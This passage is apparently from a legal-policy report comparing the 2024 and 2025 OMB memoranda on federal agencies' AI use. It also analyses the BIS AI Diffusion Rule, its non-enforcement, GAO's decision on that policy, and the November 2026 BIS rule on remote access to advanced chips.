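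| Ending the use of a system that does not comply | Both categories | All high-impact AI | Kept |

The number of listed practices fell from fifteen to seven, but this overstates the change because OMB merged several of them. For example, independent evaluation became part of the impact assessment. By Friedler and Selbst's count, the whole document shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. They caution that some language on discrimination may have been dropped because it was redundant once there was only one category. They still see a deliberate move away from equity, given the administration's hostility to equity policies elsewhere, and from individual rights towards general risk management.

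The 2024 memorandum also directed agencies not to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. Its successor has no such test but calls for a description of the expected benefits and potential impacts, an analysis of costs, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. The signature at least identifies someone to hold responsible if the system causes harm.

### Waivers, exemptions and deadlines

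Both memoranda let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular system after finding, in a written assessment, that compliance would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. OMB copied these provisions into the new memorandum almost unchanged.

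The 2025 rules loosened the process for deciding that a use on the presumed list falls outside the category. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under the 2025 rules, "an appropriate agency official" can decide it and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer must give OMB the decision on request. The agency must still publish a summary. Such a decision matters more than a waiver because it exempts the system from every minimum practice.

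The White House also began to describe the chief AI officer's job with more emphasis on promoting AI. In an April 2025 fact sheet quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, it called these officers "change agents and AI advocates". They already had to promote innovation under Biden, so the conflict between encouraging AI and policing it is not new.

The 2025 memorandum added an exemption for pilot programmes of "limited scale and duration" but set no numerical limit on either. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot. The agency must follow the minimum practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part.

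Under Biden's rules, agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024, though OMB could extend the deadline for a particular use by up to one year. OMB rescinded these requirements about four months after the December deadline. The new memorandum gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document compliance. An agency that had missed the original deadline gained up to 16 months and had fewer duties to meet.

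### A model that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to score benefit claims for signs of fraud. The agency holds payment on the 2,000 highest-scoring claims each year while investigators examine them, and the investigators decide whether to deny each claim.

Under the 2024 memorandum, OMB presumes that this model is rights-impacting, because OMB's list of such uses includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The agency must follow the general practices and the additional ones for rights-impacting AI. For instance, it must test whether the model wrongly flags honest claimants from one ethnic group more often than others. If an investigator denies a claim after the model flagged it, the agency must generally tell the claimant that AI contributed to the decision, though it can delay the notice during an active law enforcement investigation. It does not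 have to let claimants opt out, since the memorandum exempts systems used solely against fraud.

The 2025 list also includes fraud detection, and this model is almost certainly high-impact because its score is the principal basis for holding payment, and a delayed benefit materially affects someone who needs it. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the human investigator doesn't change that. The agency must still test and monitor the model and, when appropriate, offer a timely human review and appeal. It no longer has to run the specific test for disparities between groups or tell the claimant about the model. Claimants can still challenge the denial but may not know to ask how the model picked them out.

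If the agency stopped holding payments and used the score only to decide which claims investigators read first, the ranking would still influence who loses benefits. The 2024 presumption would therefore apply unless the chief AI officer rebutted it. Under the 2025 wording, a lower-ranking official could conclude that the investigator's own findings are the principal basis for every denial, so the model is not high-impact. The agency could then use it without following any of the minimum practices.

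### How compliance can be checked

A claimant cannot enforce these practices directly, because both memoranda state that they create no rights or obligations for the public. Some commenters on the 2023 draft asked OMB to set additional consequences for agencies that failed to comply. The main sanction in both memoranda is that the agency must stop using the system, and the agency enforces this itself.

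Agencies must publish three kinds of record that outsiders can use: new compliance plans (due by 30 September 2025), annual inventories, and summaries of their waivers and exemptions. The plans are the weakest evidence because documents such as the Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) describe how an agency intends to comply but do not establish that it tested any particular model.

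How much an inventory can reveal depends on what OMB asks agencies to include. For the 2024 inventories, OMB required details of each system's risks and what the agency had done about them. When Friedler and Selbst wrote in 2025, it was not yet clear whether the new administration would keep those questions. Without them, an inventory could list a fraud model but omit whether anyone had tested it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish individual entries. Since agencies write all these records themselves, an independent check requires an auditor, such as GAO or an agency's inspector general, to compare the records with the systems in use.

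### Whether the statute explains the replacement

Trump's administration replaced the rules for agencies within three months of taking office. The obvious explanation is that Congress required a memorandum on the subject. OMB partly supports this in a footnote, where it states that the 2020 act required it to issue the new memorandum.

The act required an update by 28 March 2026, so OMB could have left Biden's version in place for almost another year. It acted earlier because Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave it 60 days to revise the memorandum. The revision took 70 days.

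The act also does not explain much of the content. It calls for recommendations and best practices, but OMB kept binding requirements that went well beyond these, even after Trump had revoked the order behind them. Discriminatory effects are among the few risks named in the act, yet OMB heavily cut the provisions on discrimination. It kept references to unlawful discrimination, perhaps partly because of the act, but dropped the specific tests.

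Alternatively, the new administration may have wanted most of the policy anyway. Trump told OMB to revise the memorandum, not just withdraw it. His own 2020 order had already set principles for government AI and started the inventories, and Biden never revoked it. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, said the new policies would increase public trust while spending taxpayers' money efficiently. There is a practical reason to believe him, even though officials naturally praise their own policies. An administration that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly has to tell them who may approve a system and what to do when it fails.

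Habit and time pressure probably contributed too. Friedler and Selbst found that OMB had kept much of the old text and rearranged some of it, as one would expect from staff with 60 days to revise a long document.

The statute probably mattered most by making it harder to leave agencies with no policy. Even that is uncertain, since OMB had already gone two and a half years past the first deadline. Comparing the memorandum with the reporting thresholds doesn't settle the question, because the two cases differ in more than their statutes. The thresholds imposed duties on private companies that the administration wanted to free from regulation, while the memorandum applies to the government's own staff and systems.

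OMB must keep the memorandum updated until 2036. A later OMB could meet that duty with a document that recommends testing, lists best practices on discrimination and provides a template for compliance plans. The document would not have to include a high-impact category or ever require an agency to stop using a system.

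## The AI Diffusion Rule and the decision not to enforce it

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule a week before Trump returned to office. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips exporters could send to most countries and added a control on the export of model weights. It was already a binding regulation on private companies when he took office, whereas the memoranda applied only to government agencies and BIS never finished its reporting rule for developers.

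The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the *Federal Register* two days later. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and BIS gave them until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. BIS said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. It also gave the new administration almost four months to decide what to do about the rule before anyone had to comply.

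BIS based the rule on the Export Control Reform Act. The rule therefore remained intact when Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, even though BIS had reused the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations and quoted its definition of model weights.

### Three groups of countries

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. The rule also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of area was high enough.

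Exporters already needed a licence to send such chips to China and certain other countries. BIS extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions that varied by country.

| Group | Examples | Rule for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based there, if the buyer signs a certification |
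| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Licence needed and normally refused, as before |
| All other countries | Poland, Switzerland, India, Saudi Arabia | Licence needed, normally granted up to a national quota and refused above it |

Where a company was headquartered mattered as well as where it operated, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, did not qualify for the exception for partners.

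Each country in the last group had a total quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which implies about 15,800 TPP each. A government could get up to double the quota by giving the United States security assurances. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 such chips, without a licence. BIS added an exception for companies that needed chips to develop, make or store other chips. It also let exporters send most chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the embargoed group.

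Larger data centres could apply to become "validated end users", accepting security conditions in return for higher limits. A validated company based in a partner country could build in most of the world, but could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner countries and no more than 7% in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

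A validated company based elsewhere had a separate limit for each country it operated in. The limit began at 633 million TPP, about 40,000 chips, in early 2025 and rose to 5.06 billion, about 320,000 chips, in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep the clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

Under these rules, a Polish company that wanted 55,000 chips in mid-2025 would have needed about 869 million TPP, more than Poland's entire three-year quota. It could still have bought them if the Polish government had obtained a higher quota, or if BIS had validated the company, which would have given it a limit of 949.5 million TPP at that point. Before the rule, the exporter would not have needed a licence.

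BIS set no quotas for the years after 2027. It planned to review the quotas annually with the State, Energy and Defense departments, so a later administration could have greatly loosened the limits without abandoning the system.

### The threshold for model weights

The rule required a licence to export a model's unpublished weights if its training, including fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS chose that threshold because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world, so a new control would have little effect on them.

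BIS expected to refuse licences for companies based outside the partner countries, since anyone who steals the weights can copy them and send them anywhere. A company based in a partner country could keep weights in most other countries without a licence if it stored them securely enough. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces.

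The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. BIS warned cloud providers in the United States to be careful when training a controlled model for the US subsidiary of a company based outside the partner countries, because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent.

BIS allowed this threshold to rise as open-weight models improved, without a new administration or any other official having to change it. It exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If a developer published an open model as capable as a closed one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer need a licence.

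### The reasons for the rule and the objections

BIS was trying to close a gap in the controls on China. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover to buy restricted chips. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see who was buying large quantities and where the chips went. BIS also wanted the largest training clusters to be in countries where theft and diversion were less likely, because it expected the next generation of models to help people build weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

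The Biden administration accepted that foreign companies would find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers needed data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), presented the rule as good for both innovation and national security.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, called the rule misguided, arguing that it would control technology already common in consumer hardware and weaken America's lead without improving its security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected that the government was rushing out a major change days before a presidential transition, without properly consulting the industry. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list of partners, and the European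 Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The Commission had a good point, since the EU is a single market and the rule treated Germany and Poland very differently. The argument that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers is harder to assess because it depends on how soon those suppliers could offer comparable chips in large numbers. BIS estimated the extra paperwork, about 800 more submissions from companies, but not how many chips were reaching China through other countries, so it was difficult to weigh the benefit of the quotas against the lost sales.

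Some in the industry wanted parts of the rule to be stricter. Anthropic supported it in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the limit for orders without a licence, because smugglers might get around the licence requirement by placing many small orders. The rule had received 67 comments by mid-May, according to the official docket (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS announced its decision not to enforce the rule two days before the comment period closed.

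### The press release of May 2025

Commerce published its announcement in two versions. According to GAO, the department wrote in a PDF dated 12 May 2025 that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page dated 13 May that it had "announced" one. In both, Commerce promised to formalise the rescission by regulation and to issue a replacement rule later.

Because of this ambiguity, coverage differed on whether the department had rescinded the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that it had, whereas Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) told clients, more accurately, that it had initiated a rescission. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) also used "initiated" on 13 May, and a note added three days later said that BIS had published an updated release.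 BIS may have changed the verb in that update, but the update could have been about something else.

In the web version of *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), Commerce announced that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the bureau, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The instruction took effect immediately, two days before companies had to start complying. Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". On the same day, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, and of chips being diverted through supply chains.

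Instead of issuing a press release, BIS could have repealed the Diffusion Rule immediately or published a short amendment postponing the compliance date, because the export act exempts it from notice and comment. The press release took even less work, since BIS did not have to draft new regulatory text or decide what would replace the quotas. Because it was not amending the regulations, it presumably did not have to notify the two congressional committees in advance either.

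Diplomacy may have influenced the timing. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on 13 May, and Nvidia announced that day that it would supply chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. The rule would have set a quota for Saudi Arabia.

Congress could also have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act in early 2025, but this would have barred BIS from issuing a similar one. The administration planned its own system of chip controls, so it had some reason to avoid that restriction.

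### A rule in the Code but not in use

After May 2025 the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the worldwide licence requirement, the quotas and the model-weight threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security record shows that the government's agenda of planned regulations listed the project as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but this listing did not repeal the rule. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, still contained the exception for partner countries, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, after an update on 7 August 2026.

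Leaving the text in place made the older chip controls harder to read, because BIS had written the Diffusion Rule into existing paragraphs rather than a separate chapter that everyone could ignore. One of those paragraphs had required a licence to send the fastest chips to China, and the rule extended it to the whole world. BIS clearly meant to go on restricting sales to China, so its staff had to enforce the paragraph for some countries and disregard it for others. An exporter had to consult an earlier version of the Code to see which countries it had covered before the rule.

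### GAO's decision on the press release

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If it was, Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO asked Commerce for its legal views in December, received them at the end of January and issued decision B-337935 on 12 May 2026.

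Commerce argued that it had taken no final action. Under the test it relied on, a person can sue over an agency's action only if the action completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. Commerce said the press release was only the first step towards a new regulation, and the part about enforcement was just a notice to the public of how it meant to use its discretion.

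GAO replied that the test was designed for lawsuits and did not determine what Congress may review. It then considered the two parts of the announcement separately.

GAO agreed with Commerce that the rescission was not yet a final action for Congress to review, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. But GAO considered the instruction on enforcement final, because Commerce was not asking for comments on it or treating it as a draft, and could not point to any procedure that might still change it. GAO contrasted the instruction with draft guidance from NIST in 2024, which was not a rule because NIST had asked for comments and planned to revise it.

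An agency's announcement counts as a rule under the act if it applies generally and to the future and carries out a policy. GAO found that the enforcement policy met each condition. GAO then had to decide whether the policy fell under an exception for internal procedures that do not substantially affect anyone outside the agency. Commerce cited the first two decisions below, and GAO also discussed the others.

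| Earlier GAO decision | What the agency had done | Was it a rule under the act? | GAO's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | The Justice Department adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting illegal entry | No | The immigration statutes had not changed, only the use of prosecutors' time |
| July 2023 | Homeland Security ended a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico to await proceedings | No | Migrants' legal rights had not changed, and officials went back to deciding case by case |
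| January 2024 | The Education Department eased the penalties for missed student-loan payments for 12 months | No | Borrowers still owed the payments and interest, and the penalties would return |
| January 2026 | The credit union regulator ended a duty to report income from overdraft fees | Yes | The change removed an obligation and encouraged credit unions to alter how they operated |

GAO held that the chip policy was closest to the credit union case. Commerce had decided in advance not to enforce the rule against anyone, which in practice suspended the licensing and reporting duties. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which weakened its argument that the policy was an internal matter.

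The comparison is imperfect because the credit union regulator had withdrawn its requirement, while the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, as GAO acknowledged. Commerce could reasonably have argued that exporters had the same obligations as before and that it was only declining to enforce them, much as borrowers still owed their loan payments. The better distinction is that the Education Department had told borrowers when penalties would resume, while Commerce had told exporters that it intended never to enforce the rule.

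GAO accepted too easily that procedure was holding up the rescission. It cited notice and comment among the steps Commerce had yet to take, but BIS is exempt from that procedure for export rules and had relied on the exemption when it issued the Diffusion Rule. Because Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule but left the formal repeal for later, it could delay review of the repeal for as long as it chose not to finish it.

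### What the decision could not do

On GAO's reading, the non-enforcement policy had no proper legal basis because Commerce had not submitted it to Congress. But GAO's decision did not restore enforcement, since GAO could not order BIS officials to investigate exporters and the act bars courts from reviewing whether agencies have complied with it.

The decision mainly gave Congress a chance to vote on the policy. A joint resolution cancelling it would still have needed Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Thirty senators could have forced the resolution out of committee, so the Democrats had enough votes to bring it to the Senate floor, but not to pass it without Republicans.

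Even a successful resolution might have achieved little. It would have cancelled the general policy and barred Commerce from adopting a similar one, but BIS could still have declined to pursue exporters case by case. BIS could probably also have formally repealed the rule, though opponents might have argued that a repeal was too similar to the cancelled policy.

It is unclear whether Commerce submitted the policy after the decision or whether any member introduced a resolution against it.

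### Why courts rarely review non-enforcement

A court was even less likely than Congress to bring the rule back. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection sued the Food and Drug Administration for refusing to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

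The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its limited staff and money, its chances of winning a case, and whether the case fits its priorities, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess those choices. It also said that an agency that doesn't act isn't using its power to coerce anyone, and it compared a decision not to enforce to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a statute that tells the agency when to enforce. The Court also left open what should happen if an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties under a statute. Kessler's instruction was a general policy, which makes it a better candidate for review than the refusal in *Chaney*. But the export act never required BIS to set worldwide chip quotas, and BIS was still enforcing other chip controls. A court could easily conclude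 that BIS had dropped one of its own policies without abandoning its statutory duties.

A challenger would probably not have got that far, because *Chaney* is about review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the export act exempts BIS from that review. The Constitution requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, but courts have been very reluctant to order enforcement on that basis.

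Finding someone with the right to sue would also have been difficult. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not challenge federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest, even though the states claimed the guidelines cost them money. A person worried that chips sold to Poland might end up in China would have had a much less direct injury. The exporters were the companies most directly affected by the chip policy, and they had no complaint.

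### The risk that companies still carried

Kessler's instruction protected exporters only as long as officials followed it. The government generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty or bring criminal charges. In 2024 Congress extended this period to ten years for violations of sanctions under the President's emergency economic powers, but not for violations of the Export Control Reform Act.

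If an exporter had sent the Polish company its 55,000 chips without a licence on 16 June 2025, the government would have had until June 2030, about 17 months into the term of Trump's successor, to take action. The maximum civil penalty under the export act is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At $30,000 a chip, the sale would have been worth $1.65 billion, so the penalty could in theory have reached $3.3 billion. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

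Repealing the rule later would not necessarily have removed the risk. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation* (1936), the government charged a company with selling machine guns to Bolivia during an arms embargo that President Franklin Roosevelt had since lifted. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead because the company was accused of breaking the embargo while it was in force. A repeal can protect past exporters more clearly if its terms expressly cover them.

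A large penalty was still very unlikely. An exporter could have argued that the government had publicly said the rule would not apply. The Supreme Court accepted a similar defence in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), where it held that a company accused of polluting a river should have been allowed to show that official regulations had misled it. The press release supported such a defence less strongly, because Commerce had promised not to enforce the rule but had not declared the exports lawful. A judge or jury might not have given that difference much weight.

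The remaining risk mattered more in private dealings. Lenders and buyers often ask a company to confirm that it complies with all export laws, and a cautious lawyer could not ignore a rule still in the Code. Export regulations also prohibit companies from knowingly financing, reselling or servicing illegally exported goods. A bank that lent against the Polish data centre therefore had its own reason to ask whether the chips had needed a licence.

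Exporters who wanted to use the rule's new permissions could not be sure they still applied. Sending advanced chips to Saudi Arabia had required a licence before the rule, but the rule's text allowed orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year without one. An exporter could argue that this exception was still law because BIS had never repealed it, but Commerce was treating the whole rule as if it were gone. A promise not to enforce a rule can excuse a company from a duty, but it is much less clear that such a promise can take away a permission that is still in the regulations.

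Companies could have asked BIS for advice or applied for a licence anyway, and the largest could afford lawyers to handle this. Smaller exporters had to decide whether to follow the published regulations or a press release that contradicted them.

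## The November 2026 rule that replaced it

Commerce sent the White House a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule to review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it on 13 March. On 19 November, BIS published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and added new chip controls.

### The draft that Commerce withdrew

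Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft would have set stricter conditions for larger quantities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, exporters could have obtained quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Medium-sized projects would have needed Commerce's permission before anyone could apply for a licence, and buyers would have had to disclose how they used the chips and let US officials inspect their sites. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would probably have needed its government to negotiate security assurances with the United States. It would also have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

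National Law Review (2026) estimates about 54,000 TPP for a chip of this generation, so the top tier would have started at roughly 10.8 billion TPP, nearly 14 times the three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule gave most countries. The draft was therefore much looser on quantity, but the investment condition could have made the chips far more expensive to deploy. Export licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure in those countries.

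The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking site without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage. Tom's Hardware thought officials probably disagreed about how to balance national security against selling American technology abroad. The announcement of the November rule gives some support to the idea of a disagreement. In it, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the phrase as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

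### What changed in the Code

The main changes, most of which appear in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), were as follows.

| Control | Effect of the November rule |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips | Removed |
| Country groups and quotas | Removed |
| Licence requirement for model weights (entry 4E091 on the control list) | Removed, along with its extension to certain models trained abroad |
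| Exceptions for partner countries and small orders | Removed |
| Special validation programme for data centres | Removed, but the general validated end user programme remains |
| Exception for companies that use the chips to develop or make other chips | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of US controls over certain chips made abroad | Kept |
| Licence requirement for chips sent to about 40 countries, including China | Restored to its earlier scope |
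| Licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese and certain other companies | Added |
| Licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Added |
| Licence requirement for advanced chips from designers that BIS does not recognise | Added |

The exceptions lost most of their purpose once the worldwide requirement was gone. The repeal of the model-weight control matters more because BIS did not replace it, so the Code no longer has a licence requirement specifically for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The repeal had little practical effect because BIS had not enforced the control, but a later administration that wants such a control will have to issue a new rule.

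The repeal also ended the situation GAO had examined in May, in which the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code but the policy was to ignore it. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the new rule states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". An exporter that shipped chips without a licence in 2025 could cite this statement in its defence, although it does not by itself promise that the government will overlook past exports.

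### Who now needs a licence

The main new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

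"Knows" here includes being aware of a high probability, and BIS expects the exporter to find out how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The control also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company counts as having access.

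BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could approve many of them. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, as long as the exporter files a report.

A data centre operator also needs a licence if it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies had 90 days to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and warns that applying by then is not enough. The firm also notes that the rule does not expressly define "significant volume", though 12 million TPP seems the natural reading.

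The requirement for the five additional countries depends on where the chips go, regardless of who uses them. BIS chose those countries because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up with prohibited users. It exempted recipients based in the United States or owned by an American parent, but their suppliers must report each month what they shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

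The rule also covers chip designers, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, whatever the destination, unless BIS treats the designer as "approved" or "authorised". Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised because of where they are based, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

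### How much computing power the threshold allows

National Law Review gives the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, a TPP of 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the 12,000,000 threshold when restricted companies have access to 758 H100s. It takes only 334 of the newer B200 chips or 223 B300s.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the Diffusion Rule's yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP for orders without a licence, but the two figures measure different things. The Diffusion Rule's limit counted all the chips a buyer received, whoever used them. The new threshold limits how much computing power a data centre can provide to restricted companies at any time, so a data centre with 100,000 chips and no restricted customers stays below it.

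With 16-bit numbers, the threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would take about 1.33 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than four years. A Chinese company renting just under 12 million TPP could train smaller models or run existing ones for its customers, but could not train one of the largest models in any useful time.

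It could apparently rent the same amount from several unconnected data centres. Combining them for one large training run would be difficult without making them "linked data centres", whose capacity BIS counts together. Running a finished model for separate groups of customers does not require linking them, so the rule is probably better at limiting training than at limiting use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds the rule unclear on whether to add up the capacity rented by different customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, neither crosses the threshold alone, but together they do.

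The threshold does not rise automatically. Twelve million TPP will meet a smaller share of a typical customer's needs as models grow, so the control will cover more ordinary contracts unless BIS raises the number. The supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s became too strict in much the same way.

### The reasons BIS gave and the procedure it used

BIS said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Those companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

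The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips there. This seems strange given the rule's aim, but it is probably because the rule regulates exports, and chips installed in the United States have not been exported.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive the week before the announcement, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). US agencies are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, over possible export violations. When the rule was announced, Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The scandal may have affected the timing, but the rule was probably in preparation well before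 Huang resigned, since it is 132 pages long and lawyers had long expected it.

BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, and companies had to comply from the day it appeared in the *Federal Register*. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027 but does not delay compliance. BIS could skip advance comment because of the export act's exemption from notice and comment, which it had also used for the Diffusion Rule. Chips already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

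Congress did not vote on the rule. The lookback provision of the Congressional Review Act should give the Congress that meets in January 2027 time to cancel it, but a resolution would have to cancel the whole rule. In principle, that would remove the new controls and put the Diffusion Rule back in the Code. Members who wanted to keep the repeal but drop the data centre control, or the reverse, would need an ordinary law.

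### Whether the export act covers rented computing power

BIS had previously told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly extend its powers to remote access but has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and questions whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

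Support for the bill is weak evidence on its own. An agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, and courts usually give little weight to bills that did not pass. The 2009 opinion is a bigger problem because it interprets the same basic concept of an export.

BIS's legal authority may be stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. The export act clearly allows BIS to regulate shipments of new chips, and BIS has long made licences depend on how the buyer will use the goods. It is harder to justify the duty on an operator that already has the chips and takes on a Chinese customer. For that, BIS relies on the term "in-country transfer", which it says includes a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one. The 90-day deadline for existing services has the least support, because an operator that simply continues its contracts has neither moved the chips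 nor changed their use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition a licence for those services would lift.

Courts may not settle this soon, because the export act rules out the usual kind of lawsuit against a regulation. If the government prosecuted an operator, the operator could argue that BIS exceeded its powers, but few companies will want to risk prosecution when they also need BIS's permission to buy more chips.

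### Renting that BIS says was already unlawful

The rule's preamble, the explanation that precedes the legal text, also reinterprets an older control. Since October 2023 the regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country "for an entity" based in China or another restricted country. Many companies took this to cover only chips that such an entity would buy or receive. BIS now maintains that the control "is not, and has never been" limited in that way. It says the control also applies if such an entity remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that violated the control "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

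The wording gives BIS some basis for this, since a company can buy chips for someone without sending them the chips. But the phrase contains no percentage, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions gave cloud companies good reason to think renting was allowed. National Law Review mocks the new position as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable.

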